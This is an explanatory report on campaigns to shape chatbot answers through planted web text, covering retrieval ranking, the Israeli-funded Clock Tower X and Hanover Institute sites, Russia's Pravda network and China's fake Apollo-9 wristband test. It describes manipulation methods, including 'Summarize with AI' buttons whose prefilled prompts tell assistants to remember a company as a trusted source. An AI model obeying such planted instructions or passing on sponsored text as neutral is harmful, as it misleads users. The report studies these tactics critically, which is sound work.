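# Campaigns to change how AI systems describe states, companies and public figures

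## How AI systems form a description of an actor, and where a campaign can enter

Chatbots and AI search tools describe an actor, meaning a state, company or person, by drawing on text that people have put on the web. Some actors now publish text, or pay firms to publish it, so that these tools will describe them or their rivals differently. Planted text is text published mainly so that AI systems will learn, retrieve or repeat it. It can be true, which is much of why the subject is hard.

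When a user asks a chatbot whether a clothing manufacturer has stopped using forced labour, the answer can come from what the underlying language model learned before its release, from web pages the system fetches after receiving the question, or from both. A campaign on the manufacturer's behalf has to get its text into the model's training data, the fetched pages, or both.

### Training data

Training data is the text a model learns from before release. The model learns by predicting that text piece by piece, and what it retains is mostly statistical associations. If the training data on the manufacturer consists largely of old news stories about forced labour at its suppliers, the model will tend to connect the company's name with forced labour, whatever has happened since. Several thousand newer pages about a reformed supply chain might weaken that connection.

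Most of this text comes from crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and OpenAI also runs its own crawler, GPTBot. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, OpenAI said it filters out paywalled sources, sources known to gather personal information, and text that breaks its policies. A politely worded press release about the manufacturer's reforms would pass all these filters.

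Critical news stories may be less likely than planted text to enter the training data. PPC Land cites August 2024 figures showing that 35.7% of the world's top 1,000 sites blocked GPTBot and 22.1% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Newspapers that sell their text have a reason to block crawlers and people running a campaign do not, so blocking could tilt the training data towards planted text. However, the figures do not show how many of the blocking sites were news publishers.

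A developer who removes duplicate documents before training will weaken a campaign that posts one article on a hundred sites, but outsiders can't tell which developers do this or how thoroughly. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that researches disinformation, describes the methods for collecting and cleaning training data as notoriously opaque.

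### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents when a user asks a question, for the model to use in its answer. The system usually rewords the question before searching. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT typically rewrites it into one or more targeted queries, sends them to search providers, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. The question about the manufacturer might become the company's name plus "forced labour audit 2026". This favours whoever has already published a page with "audit" in the title, which may well be the company. Search Engine Land, a trade outlet, found that GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, could run from five to more than ten rounds of search for one response, while GPT-5.3 Instant typically ran two or three.

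Commercial engines keep the details of the next steps private, but Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built a research version from standard parts, with a collection of about 171,000 web documents. A program called the retriever first picks out candidate passages by matching words. It compares the query separately with each part of a page (the title, the short summary written for search engines, the headings, the machine-readable labels and the passage of body text) and then combines the resulting ranks:

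score = sum over the parts of 1 / (κ + rank of that part)

Here κ is a constant that keeps a single first place from dominating the score. Suppose that κ is 60 and that each page has only a title and a body. If one page's title ranks 1st and its body ranks 40th, the page scores 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.0264. If another page's title and body both rank 20th, that page scores 1/80 + 1/80, or 0.0250. So a title written to match the query can lift a page above one whose body is a better match.

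Next, a second model, the reranker, takes the query together with each candidate passage, scores the passage's relevance, and reorders the list. The best passages go to the generator, the language model that writes the answer and attaches the citations. Kim and colleagues write this process as A = G(q, F(q, R(q, D))), where the retriever R searches the documents D for the query q, the reranker F sorts what R returns, and the generator G writes the answer A from what F passes on. Because the generator receives only passages that the retriever found, a page the retriever misses cannot influence the answer, however persuasive it is.

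Between ranking pages and writing an answer, the system selects text from the pages. It has to extract readable text from each page's code and fit it into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. A page on the manufacturer may therefore rank well but lose its one important paragraph at this step. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) criticises earlier research for neglecting both text extraction and the limits of the context window.

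A link beside a sentence in an AI system's answer does not prove that the sentence depends on the linked page. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a research note in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, observes that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers.

### How the two routes differ

OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and search, so a website can allow one and block the other. Search Engine World, summarising OpenAI's documentation, reports that a change in a site's search permissions takes about 24 hours to have an effect. That figure doesn't cover how soon a new page will rank, but it suggests that a page can enter answers through retrieval within days. A page can enter through training only after a developer collects new text, trains a model on it and releases that model, which normally takes months or more.

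Retrieval is also easier to trace than training. An answer based on fetched pages generally includes links that a sceptical user can follow to the manufacturer's own website. An association learned in training has no label, and the user can't find out which documents produced it.

It is less clear which route's effects are easier to reverse. If a search provider demotes a planted page, or the page's owner takes it down, the page drops out of later answers. Deleting the page does not change a model that has already learned from it, and copies may survive in archives used to train later models. But what a model has learned can also change. In a commentary on Russian efforts, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) judges, without giving measurements, that the most worrying behaviours of this kind are not necessarily stable as models update and guardrails improve.

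### Intermediaries and stored memory

A campaign can also work through a source that AI systems already use heavily, such as Wikipedia, whose articles appear in training data and rank high in ordinary search. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links on 1,672 Wikipedia pages to sites of the Pravda network, a group of automated pro-Kremlin websites. The links spanned 44 languages, but nearly four-fifths were on Russian and Ukrainian pages. The count can't show that any chatbot changed an answer, and an editor may cite a propaganda site to document the propaganda. A campaign can instead build a rival encyclopedia. Ruwiki, which began in 2023 as an openly Russian copy of Wikipedia, now describes the 2022 massacre in Bucha as a "provocation", according to a report that Jewish World Review carried.

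A campaign can also enter through an assistant's stored memory, which affects one user at a time. Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation and apply them in later ones. Microsoft (2026) found companies exploiting this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it stores that instruction as though the user had asked for it. Weeks after clicking such a button on the manufacturer's blog, a visitor could ask about forced labour and get an answer that relies on the manufacturer's own account.

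Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 distinct prompts of this sort from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. These were attempts, and their success varied by assistant and over time. In several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier in its own Copilot. A user who suspects the entry is there can easily undo the damage by deleting it in the assistant's settings, but most people would have no reason to look.

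### Names for the practice

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means shaping web content so that AI systems cite it or repeat its message. The term comes from the paper *GEO* (2023), whose stated purpose was to help web content creators adapt their work to search engines that write their own answers. GEO is the successor to search engine optimisation (SEO), which aims to get a page ranked high in a list of links. The two overlap because Copilot relies on Microsoft's Bing search, and ChatGPT's version for organisations may also share queries with Bing.

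Researchers in generative engine optimization (GEO) measure success by visibility, meaning how much of a document appears in the answer and how near the top, regardless of whether it is true. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) separates cooperative rewriting, which preserves a page's meaning and the quality of the engine's answers, from adversarial methods such as inserting instructions to the model. The distinction is useful, but it concerns the effect on the engine more than honesty towards the reader, since a rewrite of a false page can meet the first criterion by preserving its meaning.

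LLM grooming is the mass publication of a narrative to make large language models (LLMs) reproduce it. The American Sunlight Project coined the term in a report of 26 February 2025, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) credits it with the phrase. The report distinguished grooming from ordinary optimisation by its malign intent. A later article by the same writers, in the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, narrowed the definition to the mass production of *false* narratives. The broader definition is better, because a campaign can flood the web with true stories chosen to mislead. Writers also apply the term to both main routes, so a claim that someone has "groomed" a chatbot may mean that its model learned the narrative in training or only that its search tool found a page containing it.

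A data void is a question on which little reliable text exists, so whoever publishes on it dominates the results. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018 for ordinary search engines. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Searches for its name returned little beyond automatically generated pages and a few stray links. One new website with modest optimisation could have reached the first page of results, and fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to a second page. Voids can also open suddenly. After the 2017 church shooting in Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, people with an agenda filled the results for its name within hours. Golebiewski and boyd doubted that removing bad pages would solve the problem, because new ones can take their place until someone writes good ones.

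The forced-labour question could easily fall into such a void. If the manufacturer is obscure, no journalist has visited its factories and the company has posted a statement, that statement may be all the retriever can find. The answer will then be one-sided even though no one has manipulated the model. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* offers this as a rival explanation for why chatbots repeat Kremlin claims. Its conditions are fairly demanding, because the user must ask something highly specific on a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's guardrails must then fail.

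Reputation laundering means passing an actor's self-interested account through seemingly independent sources so that it looks like outside judgement. The practice predates chatbots. Stanford's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* describes how the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, created think tanks and media outlets and invented their writers. Independent websites then republished some of the material, which made it look less suspicious. An article in an American military law journal cited a piece on the annexation of Crimea from one of these think tanks. An AI system that retrieved the article would find a respectable source, even though the piece it cited came from a GRU front.

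### Four questions about a text

Discussions of planted text often conflate four questions: whether the text is true, whether it discloses its sponsor, whether it poses as independent, and whether its volume is artificial. The second and third sound similar but are distinct. An anonymous web page hides its sponsor without claiming to be anybody in particular, while an institute can list a ministry among its funders in small print and still present its findings as neutral research. The answers differ across four familiar kinds of text.

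| Kind of text | True? | Sponsor disclosed? | Poses as independent? | Volume artificial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest correction | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open advocacy | Often, but selective | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Disguised advocacy | Sometimes | No, or barely | Yes | Often |
| Fabrication | No | Seldom | Usually | Often |

If the manufacturer ended its contract with the offending supplier and publishes the date and the inspection report under its own name, that is honest correction, even if it chose every heading to suit a search engine. Users benefit from finding it. Ordinary commercial promotion is open advocacy. *GEO Is the New SEO* (Kapelke, 2025) describes First Page Sage, a marketing firm with roughly 70 pages on its own site, each meant to convince AI platforms that it leads in some industry. ChatGPT reported that lists of agencies "frequently" ranked the firm first, and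 linked to the firm's own page as the source. The firm had openly disclosed its sponsorship on the page, but the chatbot's summary omitted it, so readers may not learn who sponsored a claim even when the original page tells them.

The same praise on the website of an invented "institute for ethical sourcing" would be disguised advocacy, even if every sentence in it were accurate, because it would mislead readers about who is speaking. Fabrication, the category people usually have in mind, does not require a disguise, since a company can also lie under its own name. Volume is independent of both accuracy and disguise. Automated networks repost genuine news alongside propaganda, and a thousand copies of a true report can make one source look like a consensus.

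### From intent to reader

To show that a campaign worked, an investigator has to establish, in order, that someone intended to influence AI systems, that they published the text, that a system took it up, that an answer changed, and that a reader changed as a result.

People sometimes say openly that they intend to influence AI systems. The Decoder reports that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, told a conference there that the more diverse the information is, "the more it influences the training and the future AI". More often, investigators have to infer intent. The American Sunlight Project reasoned that the Pravda network's sites were so awkward for human visitors that machines were the likelier audience, but it also listed explanations that don't involve AI, such as saturating the web with pro-Russian material. Publication is much easier to prove than intent, because investigators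 can count the pages.

Uptake means different things in training and retrieval. In training, it means that the text survived collection and filtering and went into a model. Few people outside the developer can check this directly. In retrieval, it means that the engine fetched the page, and a citation is decent evidence of that. Neither kind of uptake shows that the answer changed. To show that, an investigator has to compare the answer with the one the same system would have given without the planted text. A single screenshot is not enough, because chatbots vary their wording, and sometimes their substance, from one attempt to the next.

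The fifth link is the answer's effect on the person who reads it. A buyer for a department store might ask about the manufacturer, get an answer that credits an "independent institute" with confirming the reforms, and sign a contract she would otherwise have refused. The campaign has then done what its sponsor paid for. If she instead opens the cited source, recognises the institute as a front and looks elsewhere, the campaign has failed with her even though the first four links held.

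## What contracts, filings and network investigations show about campaigns for states

Israel's campaign to change what chatbots tell Americans is unusually well documented, because US law requires the American firms Israel hires to make their contracts public. Russia's Pravda network is far larger, but nobody has published a contract for it. The claim that it targets AI systems is an inference from its sites' design and small readership.

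### What the Foreign Agents Registration Act requires

The 1938 Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) covers people and firms that do political or publicity work in the United States for a "foreign principal", usually a foreign government or someone acting for one. They must register with the Department of Justice, file their contracts, report the money they receive and spend, and submit copies of what they distribute to the public. The material must carry a notice of who distributes it and for whom. Anyone can read the filings online. The act doesn't ban any message or require messages to be true.

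The register is therefore good evidence of what a firm promised and published, but only for firms that register. A website run from Crimea does not appear in it, so a state that hires law-abiding American contractors looks more active than one that works in secret. Israel ranks tenth in spending among the states that do appear, with $214.6 million between 2016 and 2025, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets given by Everything-PR, a public relations trade site. That sum covers lobbying and publicity of every kind.

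### Clock Tower X

Clock Tower X is the consultancy of Brad Parscale, who directed the digital side of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and managed his 2020 campaign for a time. The trade publication O'Dwyer's (2025) reported that the firm signed a four-month, $6 million agreement on 27 August 2025 with Havas Media, an advertising group working for Israel. The agreement's stated purpose was a nationwide campaign against antisemitism.

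Most of the contract concerns ordinary publicity aimed at young Americans. The firm agreed to make at least 100 "root creative assets" a month and deliver 50 million impressions (single showings of a post or advertisement) a month, according to Sludge (2025), a news site that covers lobbying. But the firm also promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy. GPT is the model family behind ChatGPT. The wording is clumsy, but it is hard to read as anything but a promise to change how chatbots frame a subject. It is unclear from the wording whether the websites should work through training data or retrieval.

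Parscale's team worked with Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which his firm invests, to decide what to publish. The team built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it would draw on their pages. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reports that the team concluded AI platforms are most likely to pick up text that is well sourced, factual in tone and tightly organised. Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, told Axios that nobody can persuade AI systems directly, and that the work only makes a client's facts more likely to be retrieved. That is a fair account of retrieval, but a page that does well in an imitation platform can do badly in ChatGPT, and the team declined to publish any data on its results with real platforms.

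The material is spread over several websites, each with its own theme. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* lists eleven. Econora covers economic cooperation between Israel and the United States, Justorium covers law, Cognitura claims to be a "research and education platform" on how radical groups recruit, and Fact Signal and Feeding You Fiction are styled as fact-checking sites. An Allyvia article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February argues that a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel would fit Trump's preference for bilateral deals. *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, which the Quincy Institute reprinted from the investigative outlet Drop Site, describes an article asserting that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February 2026, and the sites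 were covering the war within days. *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) quotes the claim that Iranians were "already seeing in these strikes the possibility of liberation".

Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he uses the sites to influence search results and chatbots, but denied running a "foreign influence campaign". He argued that the filings disclose everything, that the sites correct false claims by Iran, and that getting accurate information into search and AI systems is "ethical and critical".

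Clock Tower X discloses at the foot of its pages that it distributes them "on behalf of the State of Israel". But the sites are disguised advocacy, because they look like separate organisations when they all represent one client. Some of the content is also doubtful. The claim about liberation generalises about a country of some 90 million people in the first days of a war, when nobody could reliably have measured their opinions.

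### Reconciling the sums and the site counts

Published figures for Parscale's contract range from $6 million to $46.5 million, mostly because they come from different dates. The largest figure is from Drop Site, and Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) repeated it on 30 July.

| Sum | Date | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|---|
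| $6 million | August 2025 | The first contract, at $1.5 million a month for four months |
| $9 million | December 2025 | The update: a $6 million lump sum plus $3 million for advertising |
| $15 million | Early 2026 | The first contract and the update added together |
| $46.5 million | July 2026 | The whole engagement, including work unrelated to chatbots |

It is unclear whether the $9 million replaced the first $6 million or was added to it. Shaw describes an expansion from $6 million to $9 million, and Axios put Israel's payments to the firm at $9 million. But the Washington Examiner treats the lump sum and the advertising budget as terms of a newer contract that followed the monthly payments, which would bring the total to $15 million. A joint article by Responsible Statecraft and the Intercept supports the higher total, because it found that Parscale's firm had directed $13 million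 of Israel's money to other companies and allies, more than the lower total would cover. This isn't conclusive, since the firm may have received further payments before that filing.

According to the Department of Justice's index, Clock Tower X filed a contract amendment on 7 June 2026, which may be the source of the $46.5 million figure. That figure does not show how much was spent on influencing chatbots, because the firm also runs text-messaging and advertising campaigns for Israel and none of these reports gives a separate cost for the websites.

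Reports differ less on the number of sites. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* described nine brands after the December update, and Axios gave the same number for sites the team had designed for AI platforms. The Washington Examiner counted eleven, including Truth About Iran, which it described as new.

### The Hanover Institute

On 6 August 2026 a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing what looked like think-tank reports. By 14 August it had published 124 of them, totalling more than 560,000 words, with 73 appearing on two days. Wullman's *124 reports in nine days* (2026) relays this count from the Guardian. Hardly any group of human researchers could work that fast. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* tested three of the articles with Pangram, a program that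 estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed all three as machine-written, apart from the bibliographies. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) got similar results for twelve articles with another program, GPTZero. Such programs make mistakes, but the pace of publication also suggests that AI wrote the reports.

The institute names no researchers, gives no address and, as far as the Guardian could establish, does not legally exist anywhere. Its terms of use place it under the laws of the state in which it "is established", without naming the state. The company behind it is Piro, a New York production firm that works for Havas, which works for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. The institute defends its anonymity on its "about" page, arguing that a finding should be judged by its sources and that the subject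 attracts harassment. Harassment is a real risk, but readers see only the sources an author selected, and they can't judge that selection without knowing who made it and who paid.

Nearly every headline is a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" That should help a retriever match the page to the user's query. The reports are also built around questions. Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) opens with five key findings, uses further questions as headings, answers each immediately, and closes with six "frequently asked questions" that repeat the same numbers. One statistic, that a model declined 56% of ordinary prompts about Jewish people, appears seven times. Almost any passage taken from the report would still read as a complete answer with a figure in it. The site also has a file called llms.txt, which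 404 Media describes as a page that makes a website easier for language models to scrape.

The opening paragraph of the same report gives an impossible average. It puts the success rate of attempts to draw biased content from six models between 0% and 76%, "averaging 75.7%". Six rates in that range that include a zero cannot average more than about 63%, and the six in the report's own chart average about 51%. The writer, or the program, has combined the range for antisemitic content with an average over eight kinds of bias. A chatbot that copied the sentence would repeat the error and cite the report as its source.

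The reports shape descriptions of Israel's conduct mainly through selection and framing. Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) begins by stating that "no court has entered a verdict" and counts "zero trials and zero convictions". An International Criminal Court warrant is not a conviction, but such trials take years and require the suspect's arrest, so the lack of a verdict is weak evidence about whether the crimes took place. The Guardian found the point about missing verdicts in 20 of the 124 reports. It also found that 88 reports cited one 2022 study of antisemitic comments on Facebook a total of 454 times, which can make a single study look like a large body of research.

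Some of the output doesn't look like simple propaganda. One report calls foreign funding of universities a "weak" explanation for antisemitic incidents, although the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has promoted that theory. Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) correctly debunks an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. Concessions and sound reports like these lend credibility to the rest, whether or not Piro planned it. The Rothschild report also shows an interest in which sources chatbots use. It put 20 versions of the question to ChatGPT with web search on, recorded the type of every source cited, and noted that AI assistants increasingly cite Reddit.

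Piro's aim is less certain than Parscale's because the agreement it filed doesn't mention AI, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. The firm sells a service called "AI Story Optimization" and advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". Its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg was promoting the service on LinkedIn in July, weeks before the institute's first reports.

The known payments to Piro come to $1 million. Piro invoiced Havas for $900,000 on 30 April 2026, and another $100,000 followed under a work order that The Jerusalem Post dates to 20 July and 404 Media dates to June. The April invoice covers scriptwriting and social media material, so the institute itself may have cost much less.

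Rosenberg told Politico, which first reported the filing, that Piro's job was to "put accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and to counter misinformation. The Israeli foreign ministry told the Guardian that Israel does not carry out "influence operations" in the United States and is very careful to follow American law, according to Ynet's Hebrew report *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים*. The registrations support the claim about the law. Whether the denial is accurate depends on what "influence operations" means. If such an operation has to be covert, a registered website may not count as one. But Piro's July work order was for an initiative on the foreign ministry's behalf, and under Parscale's contract Israel judges the work partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches.

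### How the sponsor drops out of sight

The foreign-agent notice on Hanover's pages comes last, below the bibliography, the links to related reports and the menus. A search tool can easily leave it out when selecting passages for the model, because a notice about Piro and LaPam is relevant to few questions about Gaza. Programs that clean web pages also often discard footers. The model can therefore answer without receiving the sponsor's name. FARA does not prevent this, because it binds the agent who distributes the material, not a company whose chatbot later summarises it.

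Drop Site's investigation suggests that this happens in practice. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, some chatbots frequently cited Parscale's sites without flagging them as part of an Israeli operation. If the answer included a link, a user could still find the notice by opening the page and reading to the end.

Payments are harder to trace than text. LaPam pays Havas, which pays the American firms. The US filings show what the American firms receive, but not what Israel paid Havas, how much Havas kept, or what it spent on contractors outside the United States. Israeli records fill only part of the gap. Ynet, again drawing on the Guardian, lists awards that LaPam made to Havas companies without competitive tender: $39 million, $29 million and $17.5 million in 2019, then $58.3 million in March 2023 for planning and buying media abroad. The Guardian searched records published up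 to 5 August 2026 and found no later payment, although Havas hired both Clock Tower X and Piro after the 2023 award. That award may still have been funding the work, or the records may be incomplete.

An intermediary can also obscure who the client is. The contract form that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June names only "HAVAS Media Network" as the foreign principal, but the Department of Justice's index lists the client as the State of Israel "via Havas Media Germany GmbH". Mediaite's *Former Trump Campaign Manager Registers as Foreign Agent for Israel* also reports that Parscale had declared in 2025 that the State of Israel "supervised" the agency. If the contractor had disclosed less, readers could have been left with only the advertising company's name.

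Broader estimates of Israel's spending are much larger. Gizmodo cites Politico's estimates that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 to influence opinion in the United States, and $1 billion worldwide. Only some of that money went to material for chatbots, and the totals don't show how much.

### The Pravda network

Viginum, the French government agency that detects foreign digital interference, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Records of the early sites lead to TigerWeb, a web company in Crimea whose founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had been running news aggregators since 2011. Viginum sorted the sites into three waves. The first, from 2013 onwards, had 147 sites for towns and regions in Russia and Ukraine. The second added 41 for Russian-speaking Ukrainians between April and December 2022, after the full-scale invasion, and the third added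 five in June 2023 for Western countries that supported Ukraine. Another 31 appeared in one week of March 2024, bringing the total to 224.

The sites publish almost no original material. They republish stories from Russian state media and posts from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, apparently automatically, and translate them by machine. The American Sunlight Project estimated their output at 3.6 million articles a year or more. Writers often quote that figure as the total for 2024, but it appears to be extrapolated from a daily rate, since 10,000 articles a day would give 3.65 million a year. The Times found over 350,000 articles in February 2025, or about 12,500 a day. By then the network published in more than fifty languages, including Welsh, Maori and a Scottish Gaelic that linguists found oddly biblical.

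The American Sunlight Project explained the sites' large output and small readership by saying that the text is meant for machines. But the sites averaged 31,000 visits a month in November 2023, while most of Parscale's sites, whose AI purpose is documented, draw a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute's reprint. Low readership is also weak evidence of purpose, because an automated site can fail to attract readers even if its owner wanted them.

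AI was probably not the original motive. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the operators had already spent years building the first 147 sites and months adding sites for Ukraine. An obvious possible motive is ordinary search ranking. A large group of sites that repeat the same names and phrases may push a story up the results in Google or Yandex, where people see the headline even if they never click. The operators could have noticed later that chatbots use search results too.

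The intended audience could also be whoever pays for the articles. A contractor paid for output needs only to report it. Parscale's contract, with its 100 assets a month, shows that a state will pay for things it can count, and a Russian agency might pay for articles in the same way. The odd Gaelic fits this explanation rather well, since an official could count the Gaelic pages without being able to read them. No published invoice or contract confirms it.

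The range of languages could also be evidence that the operators are targeting AI systems. Little reliable news exists in Maori, so a few thousand pages might fill a gap in the available data. But adding a language takes almost no effort with machine translation, so the operators would hardly need a special reason to do it. John Mark Dougan's remark to the Moscow conference shows that people sympathetic to the Kremlin have thought of targeting AI systems, though it isn't a statement of TigerWeb's plans. Internal instructions about AI crawlers would be much better evidence, as would changes to the sites that helped machines but not people.

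Influencing AI systems is thus a plausible purpose of the network since 2023, but it is unlikely to be why the network was created. The motive makes little difference to someone using a chatbot, because a system that retrieves a Pravda page receives the same text whether the operators meant it for a language model, a search engine or someone in Moscow who checks their spending.

### Other governments

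There is less evidence on other campaigns, and it concerns front organizations more than chatbots. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russia-linked ChatGPT users who had been promoting the International Burke Institute. Fortune (2026) reports that fake personas praised the institute on Facebook, LinkedIn and X. Few people saw those posts, but the users' Telegram channels each gained between 10,000 and 20,000 followers. Ynet describes a fake research institute that claimed to work from Israel, apparently the same operation, and notes that it closely resembles Hanover. The operators used AI to write text for people to read. Chatbots might also pick up the institute's pages, but neither outlet reports that the operators intended this.

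Around 2008, the US Special Operations Command launched the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, which produced foreign-language news sites for the Middle East, Central Asia and South Asia. Lawfare traces a more recent operation back to that initiative. The newer operation's content seems largely factual, and it has bought tens of millions of views through advertising. People who saw its posts on X asked the chatbot Grok a few dozen times whether the posts were true, but Lawfare attributes the operation's reach to advertising, not AI systems.

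Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the campaign group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that he had never before heard of a foreign or domestic lobbying interest manipulating search results. That may reflect gaps in disclosure as much as the rarity of such campaigns. A state that used its own staff, or contractors outside the United States, could run the same kind of campaign without appearing in the register.

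### From published pages to chatbot answers

In the Israeli campaign, Parscale's contract shows his intent, the invoices show payment, and the articles filed with the Department of Justice show what the firms published. None of these documents shows that a chatbot changed an answer. Reporters have questioned chatbots to find out whether any did, but their results conflict.

When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using language from one of Parscale's sites, the answer didn't cite any of his sites. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network either. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the Examiner that Claude's search results can vary from moment to moment and that the company works to make low-quality sources appear less often. But Drop Site concluded in July 2026 that the campaign was working, as did disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis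 of chatbot answers and training data. Responsible Statecraft wrote that Copilot and Gemini in particular had been "successfully trained" on the sites.

These findings may all be correct, since the sites had more time to gain a place in search results by July, and the reporters used different questions and chatbots. The claim about training needs more caution than the one about citations because outsiders can seldom check it. None of the published accounts compares a chatbot's answer with the one it would have given if the sites had not existed.

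According to Ynet, when the Guardian asked ChatGPT about new research from Hanover, ChatGPT linked to four reports but warned of a significant dispute over who funds the institute and why it exists. The warning probably came from news coverage in the preceding days, so exposure can make up for a missing label, at least when the question names the institute. If someone asks only whether Israel is starving Gaza, nothing in the question would lead the search tool to that coverage, and the answer could include a passage from Hanover without the warning.

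## What undercover purchases and press investigations show about campaigns for companies and public figures

When reporters questioned chatbots about Israel, they could not tell what the answers would have been without the planted text. A test with an invented product avoids that problem, because any description of the product must come from whoever invented it. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed such a test on 15 March 2026 in its annual consumer rights gala, a prime-time programme that exposes companies that cheat their customers.

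### The Apollo-9 wristband

An industry insider, whom CCTV did not name, ran the test for its reporters, according to the broadcaster's account in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒*. The insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System from an online shop. It cost 39.9 yuan (about $5), according to aritang, a personal blog. He made up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, and entered features such as "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life. The program generated more than ten promotional articles, with invented customer feedback and scores that ranked the wristband first in its industry.

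The program posted two of the articles to accounts the insider had prepared on self-publishing platforms. Two hours later, he asked a chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. Using an article posted that morning as its source, the chatbot praised the health monitoring, repeated the invented features and recommended the wristband to older people and health enthusiasts.

He then had the program post 11 more articles over three days: eight posing as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a user's review. When he asked chatbots for health wristband recommendations, this time without naming the Apollo-9, two listed it near the top.

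Those recommendations are better evidence than the chatbot's first answer. A question that names the Apollo-9 falls into a complete data void, but the invented wristband also appeared in response to a general request, which should bring up real products with real reviews. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, conflates the two results and reports that both chatbots recommended the wristband within hours. According to CCTV, the insider had to post for three days to get those recommendations.

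CCTV did not say which chatbots the insider asked, how many of them did not mention the wristband or how often he repeated his questions. The test shows that planted text can get a non-existent product recommended, but not how often it does. The sources the chatbots used may have mattered a good deal. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, cites a newspaper report that the most vulnerable models draw heavily on Douyin, Bilibili and Baidu's Baijiahao, platforms where almost anyone can publish.

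### What changed after the broadcast

A day after the programme, some users were still getting recommendations for the Apollo-9. Within a few days most chatbots were describing it as fake, according to The Straits Times' *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). News outlets across China had covered the hoax, so a search for "Apollo-9" now found articles calling it fake. The change therefore doesn't show that the chatbots had become better at judging sources, and a dishonest product that CCTV hadn't exposed would have no such coverage.

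Cheng reports that ByteDance said such systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao, and that Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's reply doesn't rule out false answers, because a model can reason correctly from a false page that its search tool has fetched. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing organisation whose founders include Alibaba and Tencent, some major chatbots began to label commercial content more clearly and changed how they choose recommendations, but its article doesn't name them. Labels help only if the system can recognise an advertisement written to look like a review.

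In late January, before the broadcast, China's State Administration for Market Regulation published its advertising priorities for the year and identified AI-generated advertising as a major challenge, according to CGTN, a state-run English-language channel. In March China still had no rules specifically on GEO, but GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, from an international network of advertising lawyers, argues that existing law covers much of the practice. The Advertising Law bans misleading claims and requires advertisements to be identifiable. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law deals with faked transactions and attacks on reputations. Rules from 2023 require companies that offer chatbots to the public to ensure truthful output.

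Xie Yongjiang, a law professor in Beijing, calls GEO a form of "stealth advertising" because it presents paid text to users as a neutral answer, with no label. His argument would cover accurate claims as well as false ones, since the offence is hiding the payment. It doesn't settle who should be liable. Brands say they don't know what their contractors do, and platforms say they only gather what is on the web. Liao Huaixue, a partner at a Chinese law firm, told the World Internet Conference that regulators give limited weight to a brand's claim of ignorance, because the brand orders the service and benefits from it.

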